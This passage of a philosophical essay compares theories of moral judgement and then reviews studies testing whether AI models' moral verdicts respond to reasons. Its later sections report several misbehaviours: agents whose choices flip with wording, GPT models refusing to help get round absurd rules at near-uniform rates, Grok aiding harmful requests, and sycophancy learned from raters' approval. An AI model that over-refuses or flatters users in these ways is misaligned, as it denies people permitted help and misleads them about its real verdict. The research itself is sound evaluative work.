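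If Darwall is right, Ruth's verdict that Daniel did wrong involves other people, but they aren't an audience for her thought, just as they aren't on Gibbard's theory. The waiter, Ruth or anyone else with the standing to object could make a demand of Daniel. Nobody has to make it, since Darwall says only that a second-personal reason depends on the possibility of addressing it to someone. So his argument needs a possible audience of people who could make or receive the demand, rather than people who could assess Ruth's judgement. The last human being could make a demand of himself. And if Daniel and the waiter had both died before Ruth got home, she could still have judged that the waiter had been entitled to tell Daniel to stop.

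## Whether moral reasons must be ones that others could accept

Ruth can't tell from Darwall's definitions which demands on Daniel are justified. A common answer is that a demand is justified if the people it affects could accept the reasons behind it. But philosophers who like this answer disagree about whether one person can work out alone what others could accept or has to ask them.

Consider a doctor, Farah, whose patient Owen drives a school bus. Before he describes his symptoms, Owen makes her promise to tell nobody. He says he has blacked out three times this month. Farah tells him to stop driving, and he refuses because he needs the wages. That night, alone, she thinks about whether to warn the bus company. (Many countries have laws about this, but suppose hers doesn't.) She concludes that it would be wrong to keep quiet.

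### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, Farah can reach this conclusion by herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes his formula from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement".

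Scanlon explained these terms in a 1982 essay. "Informed" excludes agreement based on false beliefs about the consequences of actions. "Unforced" excludes agreement that people give only because they are threatened or in a weak bargaining position. The formula assumes that everyone wants to find principles that others with the same aim couldn't reasonably reject, and what someone can "reasonably" reject depends on that aim. Someone with that aim can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

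Farah could start with the principle that doctors must keep every promise of secrecy. A child on Owen's bus could reasonably reject it, because the child might die if doctors followed it, while Owen would lose his job if they made an exception. The child doesn't have to be old enough to say so. Scanlon allows that a trustee could object on behalf of a being that can't argue for itself.

Farah might then try the principle that doctors may reveal a secret whenever this would do more good than keeping it, but her other patients could reject that principle. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, argues that promises would become meaningless if they stopped binding us whenever breaking them would benefit someone else more. Everyone has reason to want promises they can rely on, including people whose secrets Farah would never reveal.

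A principle between these extremes makes an exception when breaking the promise is the only way to help somebody in serious need. Scanlon thinks that nobody could reasonably reject a principle of this kind, but that nobody can state in advance exactly how serious the need must be. Farah has to judge whether three blackouts in a month are enough, considering how much an exception for such cases would weaken patients' trust. She doesn't need to count the children, because contractualism compares individuals' objections one at a time, and one passenger's objection would be strong enough. That passenger could also reject a principle that left the choice to the doctor, since a doctor who disliked trouble could then leave him in danger. So Farah concludes that she must speak.

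Farah has considered what Owen, the children and her other patients could say, but she hasn't spoken to any of them. Scanlon thinks morality rests on facts about the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles, so he now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism", which suggests that it rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. In 1982 he wrote that we can have an adequate justification for what we do even if others refuse to accept it. Owen may never forgive Farah, but that doesn't show that she was wrong. Nor would it help her to persuade the children's parents that blackouts are harmless, because she would know that they had accepted a bad justification.

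Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, describes philosophical inquiry in a similar way, as making up one's own mind rather than convincing other people. He still thinks we shouldn't ignore those who disagree, since they may have noticed a reason we missed. He also thinks that people learn to justify themselves partly by finding out which justifications others will accept. Farah's skill may therefore depend causally on years of arguing with colleagues, although she doesn't need them with her in the kitchen to use it.

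Scanlon does sometimes require people to speak up. When a society needs a shared norm and doesn't have one, he thinks following a good norm in private isn't enough. His examples include pollution, where one person's secret restraint makes almost no difference. People must make at least some effort to get a norm established, for instance by saying publicly that they are willing to follow it. If Farah's profession had no settled practice for dangerous drivers, she might on this view have to raise the matter with other doctors. But that would be a further duty, and she would already need to have judged that the norm was a good one.

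Critics of contractualism doubt that appealing to what other people could accept explains anything. Perhaps leaving children in danger is already wrong, and that is why nobody could defend a principle that lets doctors do it. Scanlon answers that it is puzzling how an act could simply have the property of being "not to be done", and that people's reasons for objecting to the act make this less puzzling. He also thinks these reasons explain what exceptions a principle has. Farah's case gives some support to this second claim. If she had only weighed Owen's job against the children's safety, she would have overlooked everyone else who needs to be able to trust a doctor. But if the critics are right, moral judgement depends on other people even less than Scanlon thinks.

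### Whether a reason can belong to one person

Scanlon doesn't claim that everyone naturally wants to be able to justify themselves to others. An egoist could follow all of Farah's reasoning and remain unmoved. He would agree that the children have a reason to want him to speak, just as he has reasons to avoid trouble, but deny that this gives him any reason to speak.

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, argues that this egoist misunderstands what reasons are. She begins with Wittgenstein's diarist, whose sign "S" means nothing because he can't misapply it. On her reading, to say that a word has a certain meaning is to say that one *ought* to take it in a certain way. This requires a lawgiver to lay down the rule and a citizen who can break it. Korsgaard thinks reasons have the same structure. If the danger to the children is a reason for Farah to speak, then she ought to speak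 because of it, and it must be possible for her to fail to do so.

So far, Farah can play both parts, laying down the law when she reflects and obeying or breaking it when she acts. Korsgaard brings in other people through Wittgenstein's conclusion, which rules out only a language that nobody else could ever understand. Farah could invent a language of her own, but she would have to be able to bind someone else to its meanings in the same way she binds herself. By analogy, any reason that binds her must be one she could share.

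Korsgaard adds that we can hardly help responding to one another's reasons. If you know a language, it is nearly impossible to hear its words as mere noise. She compares the space in which we think to a town square, where you may be alone but anybody can walk in by talking to you. If someone calls your name in the street, you stop. You can walk on, but then you are ignoring her, and you will probably want to give her an excuse, such as being late for an appointment. Korsgaard concludes that the caller has given you a reason to stop, even if you have better reasons to keep going.

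An egoist could reply that this shows only how easily people give in to pressure. Korsgaard answers with a case in which a stranger is tormenting you and you ask him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" He realises that he would resent it and would think the other person was obligated to stop. He would think so because he is a person, and you are a person too. By making him think about this, you have obligated him to stop. According to Beyleveld's *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, Korsgaard calls reasons "public in their very essence" in the book version of her lectures.

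The main difficulty is that "private" can mean two things. The diarist's sign is private because nobody else could understand it. Other people can understand the egoist's reasons, which are private only in the sense that they have no force for anyone else. When Owen says that he needs the wages, Farah knows exactly what he means, but Wittgenstein's argument doesn't show whether his need gives *her* a reason to do anything. A conference paper, *Social Relations and Constructivist Publicity of Reasons*, concludes that Korsgaard shows at most that all reasons are shareable in principle. It also suggests that her account may be limited to people who are directly trying to interact. If so, it may not cover the children on the bus, who don't know that Farah exists and so aren't trying to interact with her.

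Beyleveld thinks Korsgaard doesn't need Wittgenstein. If the tormentor believes that others must not hurt him simply because he is a person, it follows logically that he must not hurt other people. He could work this out alone. But he might not hold that belief. Korsgaard says that by hearing your words as words, he has already acknowledged that you and he are each someone. That seems true, but he can still deny that your pain gives him a reason to stop.

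Gert (2015), in *Wittgenstein, Korsgaard and the Publicity of Reasons*, goes further and argues that Wittgenstein's ideas count against Korsgaard's project. Wittgenstein denied that people who follow a rule must be guided by anything like a mental representation of it. Someone can go on counting in twos without consulting a formula in her head. But Korsgaard thinks human action requires people to be guided by a principle in this way. Gert also argues that Wittgenstein played down the first-person point of view and stressed the social role even of words such as "pain" and "intend", whereas Korsgaard emphasises a person's reflection on what she herself should do.

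Gert reports that Korsgaard has since emphasised that she only meant her argument to be analogous to Wittgenstein's. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought she was trying to deduce facts about reasons from facts about language. But it weakens her argument, because an egoist can accept everything she says about meanings and still deny that reasons resemble them in this respect.

### Leaving other people to their projects

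R. Jay Wallace defends a weaker view of publicity than Thomas Nagel once did. Nagel held that if you have a reason to climb Kilimanjaro, everyone else has an equally strong reason to see to it that you do. He later gave this up, and it is hard to believe that your lifelong dream gives me as much reason to act as it gives you. According to *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons* (Ayars 2024), Wallace holds that a reason for you to do something is necessarily also a reason for everyone else not to interfere. On this view, Owen's need for wages gives Farah some reason not to get him suspended, though the danger to the children outweighs it.

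Wallace thinks this follows from our best overall understanding of what people have reason to do. He doesn't try to derive it from the nature of language, or to show that the egoist is confused. Part of that understanding is that the better your reason for doing something, the better my reason for not getting in your way. For example, I should be much more reluctant to stop you from buying a house than from buying a cup of coffee.

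The pattern may have exceptions. Suppose a man has some reason to rob a bank because he wants the money. Ayars considers whether that gives the rest of us a reason not to stop him, and notes how hard it is to tell a very weak reason from no reason at all. The conference paper describes Bill, who interferes with other people's projects whenever it suits him. We seem to have less reason to leave Bill alone than to leave a considerate person alone, which is surprising if Bill's reasons bind us just because they are reasons. The paper's explanation is that people share an intention to respect one another's projects, and Bill has opted out. On that account, the publicity of reasons depends on people's actual relations with each other rather than on what a reason is.

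Ayars offers a different explanation, which works for someone thinking alone. In her view, to judge that another person should do something is to make a kind of decision on that person's behalf. If Farah judges that Owen's need for wages is a reason for him to keep driving, she is counting it in favour of his driving, so she can't consistently ignore it when she decides whether to stop him. The explanation depends on a controversial theory of what normative judgements are. But if the theory is right, Farah's own judgement about Owen commits her to taking his reasons into account, even if he never speaks to her again.

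### Why Habermas wanted a real discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) thought that nobody could establish by reasoning on their own that a moral norm is justified. In his theory, discourse ethics, the people a norm affects test it by arguing about it with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that people enter discourse when somebody disputes a claim they had relied on, and they then try to convince one another with reasons. Anyone able to speak and act may take part. Participants may question or introduce any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them.

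Habermas stated two principles, which he called (D) and (U). They can be put as follows:

(D) A norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse.

(U) A norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences and side effects its general observance is likely to have for each person's interests.

(D) connects the validity of norms with discussion, and (U) is a rule for that discussion when the norm is moral. A participant who says "This rule suits me" hasn't yet given an argument for the rule. She has to show that the others could accept what would happen if people generally followed it.

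Habermas denied that Farah could apply either principle by herself in her kitchen, as she applied Scanlon's formula, even though both contain the word "could". He had two reasons. First, people are the best judges of their own interests, and someone who imagines their replies may get them wrong. Farah assumes that Owen is worried about money, when he may be much more afraid that his former wife will use the diagnosis to keep him from his daughter. Second, people can also misunderstand their own interests, because they interpret their needs through values they picked up from those around them. Owen may think that a man who can't drive is useless, and someone should be able to challenge him about that. In a real discussion, Owen can correct Farah's picture of him and she can question how he sees himself, whereas in an imagined one she has to supply his side as well as her own.

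Habermas (1998) says that agreement depends on each individual giving a "yes" or "no" that nobody else can give for them. It also depends on each of them getting beyond a self-centred point of view, which he thought the practice of argument forces them to do.

He didn't think Farah must call a meeting before every decision. He distinguished discussions that justify a norm from discussions about how to apply one. Doctors, patients, drivers and parents can argue about when doctors should break confidences, and Farah can then apply the resulting rule at midnight. This distinction is essential in her case because consulting the parents about Owen to find out whether she may break her promise would itself break it. She can discuss the general rule without betraying Owen, but she would betray him by discussing all the details that make his case difficult.

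### Better evidence or a different kind of verdict

The obvious objection is that discussion only gives Farah better evidence. Suppose she asks some patients with epilepsy, and they say that if doctors reported blackouts, many people would hide them and go on driving without treatment. This is important, and she might never have thought of it. A second opinion on an X-ray can be important in the same way, but the first doctor had already made a diagnosis, though perhaps a poor one. Similarly, Farah may change her moral judgement after the discussion, but she had already made one before it.

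The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat pressed a version of this objection, arguing that a person could in principle weigh arguments alone, and that people need real discussion because everyone affected should share in the decision. Habermas replied that this confuses a justified norm with a fair distribution of power. A vote in which everybody has an equal say can still produce a bad rule, and the participants in a discourse want to find out which rule deserves their agreement.

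Defenders of Habermas can also say that the X-ray is a bad comparison. Whether the bone is broken doesn't depend on what doctors say, and a second opinion is evidence about it. Habermas came to hold that for a norm to be right just is for it to deserve everyone's agreement under ideal conditions for discussion, so agreement isn't evidence of some further moral fact.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks that moral facts are independent of what anybody could accept. But it doesn't show that Farah needs an actual discussion, because real discussions are never ideal. People get tired or defer to the consultant, and the children who will ride the bus in ten years can't attend. If only an ideal discussion would settle what is right, a real one is evidence of how the ideal one would go, and Farah's careful thinking is evidence too, though usually weaker. Scanlon similarly objects that accounts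 like Habermas's rest in the end on claims about what people have reason to accept, and so go no deeper than his own.

A better argument for Habermas's side is that nobody else can give your "yes" or "no". Even if a surgeon is certain that an adult patient would agree to an operation, she still has to ask if the patient is awake and able to answer. Similarly, even an excellent prediction of what patients would accept may not entitle doctors to impose a rule on them. This is a strong argument for consulting people before setting policy, but it concerns what doctors may do to others. The surgeon who hasn't asked can still judge correctly that the operation would be best. Also, a discourse can't begin until someone makes a claim that somebody else disputes, so if Farah had no moral judgement before the discussion, she would have nothing to bring to it.

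### If Farah never tells anyone why

Suppose that Farah phones the bus company the next morning, Owen moves away, and she never discusses her reasons with anyone. For Scanlon, her verdict is a moral judgement and may be completely justified. If it isn't justified, that is because she missed or misjudged somebody's reasons, and her silence matters only if talking would have helped her notice. Korsgaard would add that Farah's reasons must be ones she could have shared with Owen, but not that she had to share them. On Wallace's view, she had to give some weight to Owen's reasons for keeping his job, which she could do without talking to him again.

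For Habermas, Farah could be justified in applying her rule alone if doctors and patients had already debated it fairly. If nobody had ever discussed it, her judgement would be incomplete in one respect, because she couldn't yet claim to have shown that everyone ought to accept the rule. I think that is right about a rule for a whole profession, since Farah can't tell on her own how many patients would start hiding their blackouts. But she could know that her case for the rule was unfinished and still judge that night that it would be wrong to let Owen drive the bus in the morning.

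## Whether an AI's verdicts respond to moral reasons

Farah decided to warn the bus company because Owen kept blacking out and there would be children on his bus. If he had only driven a mower on his own land, she would probably have kept his secret. She would have made the same decision if his bus had been green instead of yellow. Suppose she had typed the case into a chatbot and got the answer that she should make the call. That is good advice, but it can be a moral judgement only if it depended on the facts in something like the way her own decision did, so that the danger to the children helped produce it and the colour of the bus did not.

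### Performance and competence

In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities discussed how to test whether an AI's verdicts respond to moral reasons. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained their main distinction to UAB Reporter (2026). Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May said it is possible to perform well without understanding.

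In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare moral judgement with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would still be bad at maths, because it would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

The difference matters most in new cases. A hospital that wants a model's advice about who should get a donated kidney can't check the advice for every possible patient in advance, so it needs a reason to trust answers nobody has checked. Haas and colleagues think competence would probably be the best evidence of reliable performance on a large scale, but they describe three problems in testing for it.

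*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Those data include the standard test questions and what experts have written about them. If a model says that you may divert a runaway trolley but may not push a man in front of it, it may have weighed the two cases, or it may be repeating one of the thousands of online discussions of them.

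Moral multidimensionality is the problem that many considerations interact, and a fact can matter in one case but not in another. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A model can therefore give the right answer by relying on a fact that doesn't matter in that case.

The problem of pluralism is that moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so testers often can't mark a verdict as just right or wrong. It is also unclear what a model should do when its users disagree with each other. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements with people's on real dilemmas. The models agreed with people when people mostly agreed with each other. When people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Haas and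 colleagues don't think a cleverly designed question will solve the problem of pluralism, and suggest that an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures may be necessary.

They do propose adversarial tests for copying and for sensitivity to irrelevant facts. The tests should use questions that no model has seen and that tempt it towards a wrong answer. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father becoming his own half-brother, which a model that relies on resemblance might mistake for incest. Testers should also reword and reformat each case, and change both relevant and irrelevant details.

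In Daniel's case, a tester could use the version in which the waiter is his brother and in on the joke, which ought to change the model's verdict. She could also change the colour of the tablecloths, or ask for one word instead of a paragraph, which ought not to change it. She needs both kinds of change, because a model that called everybody cruel would also keep its verdict when the tablecloths changed.

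### What readers' ratings measure

Some of the best-known studies instead asked people what they thought of the models' answers. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, adapted Alan Turing's idea of comparing a machine's answers with a person's and got one of the early encouraging results. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 paper by Danica Dillion and colleagues as evidence that people see models as comparable to expert ethicists. According to May, many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*.

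These findings are about how an audience receives the answers. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who has worked on several tests of models' moral reasoning, warns in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that raters often respond to irrelevant features such as length and style. Even a rater who ignores style sees only the answer, not what produced it, so she would give it the same rating if the model had copied it from a philosopher. Checking whether a model's verdicts match human ones has the same weakness, and Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mainly check for such matches.

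### Finding the facts that matter

*Discerning What Matters* also relied on readers, but Kilov and colleagues asked them to judge five skills separately. Each model or person had to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain what reasons those features gave, reach an overall conclusion and say what else it would help to know. Readers then saw two answers to the same case and chose the better one for each skill.

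The first experiment used 12 cases from published research, six models and 590 readers. The researchers had chosen the best human answer for each case. GPT-4o still scored higher than the human answers on four of the five skills, and no model scored significantly lower than them on any skill.

But someone who writes a case for a study has already decided which facts to include. A real bus driver at a medical appointment might also mention his holiday plans, a sore knee and the parking. So for their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

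This time three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out what mattered. The researchers estimated a score, β, for each system, with the human answers at zero. The chance that readers prefer a system's answer to a human one is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for picking out the relevant features, so readers would choose its answer about 58% of the time. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, so readers would choose its answer about 41% of the time, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. Once the features had been identified, none of the models was significantly worse than people at attaching reasons to them or reaching a conclusion.

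The cases in the second experiment were both new and noisy, so it is hard to say whether the models did worse because of the noise or because they had seen the earlier cases in training. The philosophers did no better than anyone else, perhaps because they have no special gift for everyday dilemmas, or because the readers couldn't tell that their answers were better. All six models are also old now.

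*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw et al., 2026) tested models' verdicts using 60 pictures and short stories, emotional or neutral, that had nothing to do with the case being judged. Adding them could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, and unpleasant ones were especially likely to lead to immoral responses. If a sad story about a stranger changes a model's verdict on Daniel, something other than Daniel's conduct is helping to produce that verdict.

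Lazar's group then ran a much larger test, reported in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They generated 1,000 cases and asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each. They then asked again after adding one of Shaw's stories, some irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. To compare the lists without relying on human readers, they used a program that turns texts into strings of numbers, with similar strings for texts with similar meanings. A perfect match scores 1, the maximum.

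The lists for the clean and cluttered versions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for a model's lists for two unrelated cases. A very small model from 2024 often scored no higher than that on the clean and cluttered versions, so the method can detect a model that loses track when clutter is added. The clutter often changed how many features the newer models listed, but apparently not what the features were about.

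This is good evidence that the newer models can still find the relevant facts in a cluttered text. However, Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same vague list every time. They also measured only which considerations the models listed, not their verdicts. A model might list the waiter's humiliation whether or not it has just read a sad story, but excuse Daniel only after reading one. So the newer models may have overcome the weakness that Shaw and colleagues found, or it may persist when they turn considerations into a verdict.

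### Mentioning a consideration and using it

*MoReBench* (2025), a test by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tries to assess that step. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something essential, to −3, for something that would badly damage an answer. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets. Chiu and colleagues concentrated on the models' chains of thought, although for some commercial models they had only summaries.

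On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 47.9% of those about how the considerations relate to one another. For example, in a case about students who use AI chess tutors, GPT-5-mini's answer made the connection that students who rely on a tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not. Scores were almost unrelated to performance in mathematics or programming, and smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because the smaller ones wrote out more of their working.

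It isn't obvious what a good score would be, so these scores may not be as poor as they look. Chiu and colleagues had experts write their own analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, about 500 words each. A perfect analysis would score 1, and the high-quality ones averaged 0.53 or 0.55, depending on which side they argued for. A thoughtful person writing 500 words doesn't mention everything on another thoughtful person's checklist.

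Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists and the models had written essays. For 100 of the cases, they asked the models to write checklists too. These captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' checklists. The same models' open answers scored between 68.2% and 71.9%.

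They also found many of the philosophers' criteria too narrow by MoReBench's own rules, under which a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 picked out the narrow ones and proposed broader versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The checklist result shows that the models can identify much of what can matter in a moral dilemma. But Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by 2026 standards, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' points in its checklists and scored only 54.4% for its open answers. If such a weak model can do nearly as well on the checklists as the best ones, a high score may mostly come from listing many sensible points. Almost any moral dilemma involves trust, safety and uncertainty about the facts, so a list that always included these would match many of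 a philosopher's criteria.

The rewritten criteria raise a similar worry, because broader criteria are usually easier to meet. "Considers the effect on patients' trust" is easier to meet than "notices that reporting Owen may lead other drivers to hide their blackouts", but the second is the thought that might have changed Farah's mind. Zhu and Lazar are right that a good answer needn't include every such thought, but if a marking scheme includes none of them, markers can't distinguish a model that has thought about Owen from one that has thought only about doctors in general.

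Kierans and colleagues' more basic criticism of tests like MoReBench is that mentioning a consideration isn't the same as using it. A model can list the danger to the children and then reach the conclusion it would have reached anyway. Another can take the danger into account without mentioning it, and lose marks. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

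### Ranking three wrongs

Another approach is to look for patterns in a model's choices that no sensible weighing of moral reasons could produce. Suppose we repeatedly ask three models which of two acts is worse, drawing each pair from mocking a stammer, breaking a promise and reading someone's diary.

| How often the model picks | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mocking over promise-breaking | 70% | 65% | 70% |
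| Promise-breaking over diary-reading | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Mocking over diary-reading | 80% | 35% | 30% |
| Does one ranking fit? | Yes | No | No |
| Does a mixture of rankings fit? | Yes | Yes | No |

Model X usually treats mocking as worst, then promise-breaking, then diary-reading. Its choices vary, but for every pair, most of them fit this ranking. Model Y usually picks mocking as worse than promise-breaking, promise-breaking as worse than diary-reading, and diary-reading as worse than mocking. These usual choices are intransitive, so no single ranking can fit them all.

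Model Y could still be using several rankings and switching between them, like a committee whose members take turns to answer. Model Z can't be doing even that. If it picks mocking over promise-breaking 70% of the time, and promise-breaking over diary-reading 70% of the time, then at least 40% of its rankings must contain both preferences, because 70 + 70 − 100 = 40. Any ranking that contains both also puts mocking above diary-reading. So Model Z should pick mocking over diary-reading at least 40% of the time, and it does so only 30% of the time. For Model Y the minimum is 30%, and it manages 35%. In general, if P(A, B) is the probability of judging A worse than B, a mixture of rankings requires

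P(A, C) ≥ P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on five models. They used short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which made 21 pairs. They presented each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. A single ranking fitted 36 of the sets. Only 8 passed a stricter test, in which the model had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings fitted 13.

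Swapping the order of the two descriptions also changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set from Grok, the swap moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. If a model's verdict depends on which wrong comes first, the model is probably not weighing the wrongs themselves.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had clear rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But those rankings didn't match any of the individual sets of answers that were averaged. Researchers who looked only at the averages could have concluded that the models share a stable moral outlook.

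The test measured something closer to a snap reaction than to Ruth's thinking on the bus. The models had to answer with a single number, and the researchers recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2", which required turning reasoning off. They left out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't reveal these probabilities. The models tested, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, were no longer the strongest available by November 2026. Whether the same models would be more consistent if they could reason first is an open question.

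A consistent ranking is necessary only for some kinds of moral competence. Someone choosing the least harmful of several military targets has to compare wrongs, and if her comparisons go in a circle, she can't be picking the least bad one. Ruth didn't have to compare Daniel's cruelty with anything. She could be an excellent judge of cruelty and still get muddled if asked to rank it against disloyalty and unfairness.

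Consistency is not sufficient either. A model that always chose the act with the longer description would produce a complete ranking with no cycles, provided that no two descriptions were equally long, but the ranking would have nothing to do with morality.

People might pass this test. Wasson and colleagues cite recent work in which human moral judgements were transitive, but they also cite evidence that people's moral choices can reverse when the order or framing changes. Researchers can't read a probability off a person's first word, so they have to ask her many times and count the answers. Pooling answers in this way made the models look more orderly than they were, and it could do the same for people.

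### When the wording changes

The sceptics' best recent evidence comes from models acting as agents, which take actions rather than give advice. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans put nine frontier models into three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but waiting may let the chemicals spread. It can enter a code to intervene or leave the decision to a human.

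Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each story, with the same facts in different words, and raised the stakes in five steps, in this case from a contained leak to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They didn't say which choice was right. A coherent agent should choose the same way whatever the wording. It may change its mind as the harm grows, but it shouldn't keep going back and forth. It should also choose predictably, and never take an option that everyone involved thinks is worse than another allowed option.

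None of the nine models behaved coherently across all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points, with the stakes held constant, so the model acted almost every time with one wording and almost never with another. Both options were defensible, which makes some wavering understandable, but not a shift this large. Doing well in one job also didn't predict doing well in another.

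Oh and Demberg (2025) tested earlier models in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* and found that the models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Models can also change their verdicts to suit the user rather than in response to the case.

A verdict that never changes can be just as unresponsive to moral reasons. Lazar describes an experiment in which users asked models to help them get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would do no harm. The users also made requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rates whether or not the rule deserved respect, while Grok erred the other way and helped with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of request. A model that refuses everything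 may be consistent, but its answer doesn't depend on whether the rule is just.

Lazar is nonetheless the most persuasive optimist. He says that one of the best models, given a personal dilemma and allowed to reason, will almost certainly produce a more sophisticated and sensible answer than most people would. A few years ago, he thought aiming for even minimal moral competence in AI was hopeless. He attributes the refusals to how companies train their models after the initial text prediction, not to an inability to see that a rule is absurd. He thinks developers have solved, or could solve, the problem of getting models to pick out what matters in a written case and reason about it. Current models' main shortcoming is a lack of coherence between their judgements in different cases.

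That seems broadly right about what the models can recognise, although much of the evidence comes from Lazar's own group. There is less reason to think that what they recognise determines their verdicts. If a model can explain in one conversation why the school matters, but then decides whether to stop the leak based on how somebody phrased the report, the school didn't determine its decision.

People respond to irrelevant influences too. The students who punished more when an experimenter would know about it were responding partly to something other than the defector's conduct, so it would be unfair to demand that a model be immune to every such influence. Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than they affect people. But we wouldn't say that a magistrate was weighing the evidence if her verdicts nearly always depended on which of two synonyms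 the charge sheet used.

A magistrate can also be careful with theft cases and bad at drug cases. We would say she judges thefts on their merits, even though we wouldn't trust her with the drug cases. Similarly, a model might reliably stop calling Daniel cruel when told that the waiter is in on the joke, however the case is worded and whatever other details are included, and still be erratic about chemical leaks. Its verdict on Daniel would then respond to the reasons that bear on it.

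## Whether an AI's verdicts change with the listener

A model whose verdict on Daniel depends on the waiter's humiliation may also be influenced by who is asking. Suppose Daniel describes the dinner to a chatbot and asks whether he did anything wrong. It answers no, because he was only trying to make his friends laugh. Later the waiter describes the same dinner to the same chatbot and asks whether Daniel did anything wrong, and it answers yes. It is then hard to say what the chatbot's own verdict is.

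This suggests a second condition for counting an AI's output as a moral judgement. A judgement is the judge's own only if it doesn't depend merely on who is listening. Listeners can still change a verdict by supplying reasons. If Daniel explains that the waiter is his brother and was in on the joke, the AI should change its verdict, but it shouldn't do so just because Daniel would be hurt to hear it.

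Ruth's silence raised the question of whether a judgement needs an audience. With chatbots, the worry is that the audience has too much influence. Companies train them partly on human approval, so they may end up fitting their answers to what the user seems to want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy.

People also adjust what they say to suit the listener. Ruth might have told Daniel that his impression was harmless to keep the peace, but she would have been hiding the verdict she reached on the bus. If a chatbot tells Daniel and the waiter opposite things, it isn't clear that it has an underlying verdict at all.

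### How approval gets into the answers

To train a chatbot on ratings, a company shows people two replies to the same message and asks which is better. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which replies people will prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce more replies that the second model scores highly.

Suppose a man in Daniel's position asks whether he was cruel. One reply says he was, and the other says he obviously meant no harm. If raters pick the gentler reply a little more often, training will make gentle replies more common, even if no rater wanted the AI to flatter people. Adam Smith distinguished being praised from deserving praise. Training rewards replies for being praised, so it favours those that deserve praise only as far as the raters can tell the difference.

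*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small bias of this kind in collections of ratings that developers use. When users asked for advice, 38% of the replies that raters preferred validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the replies they rejected. The preferred replies were also slightly more likely to hedge.

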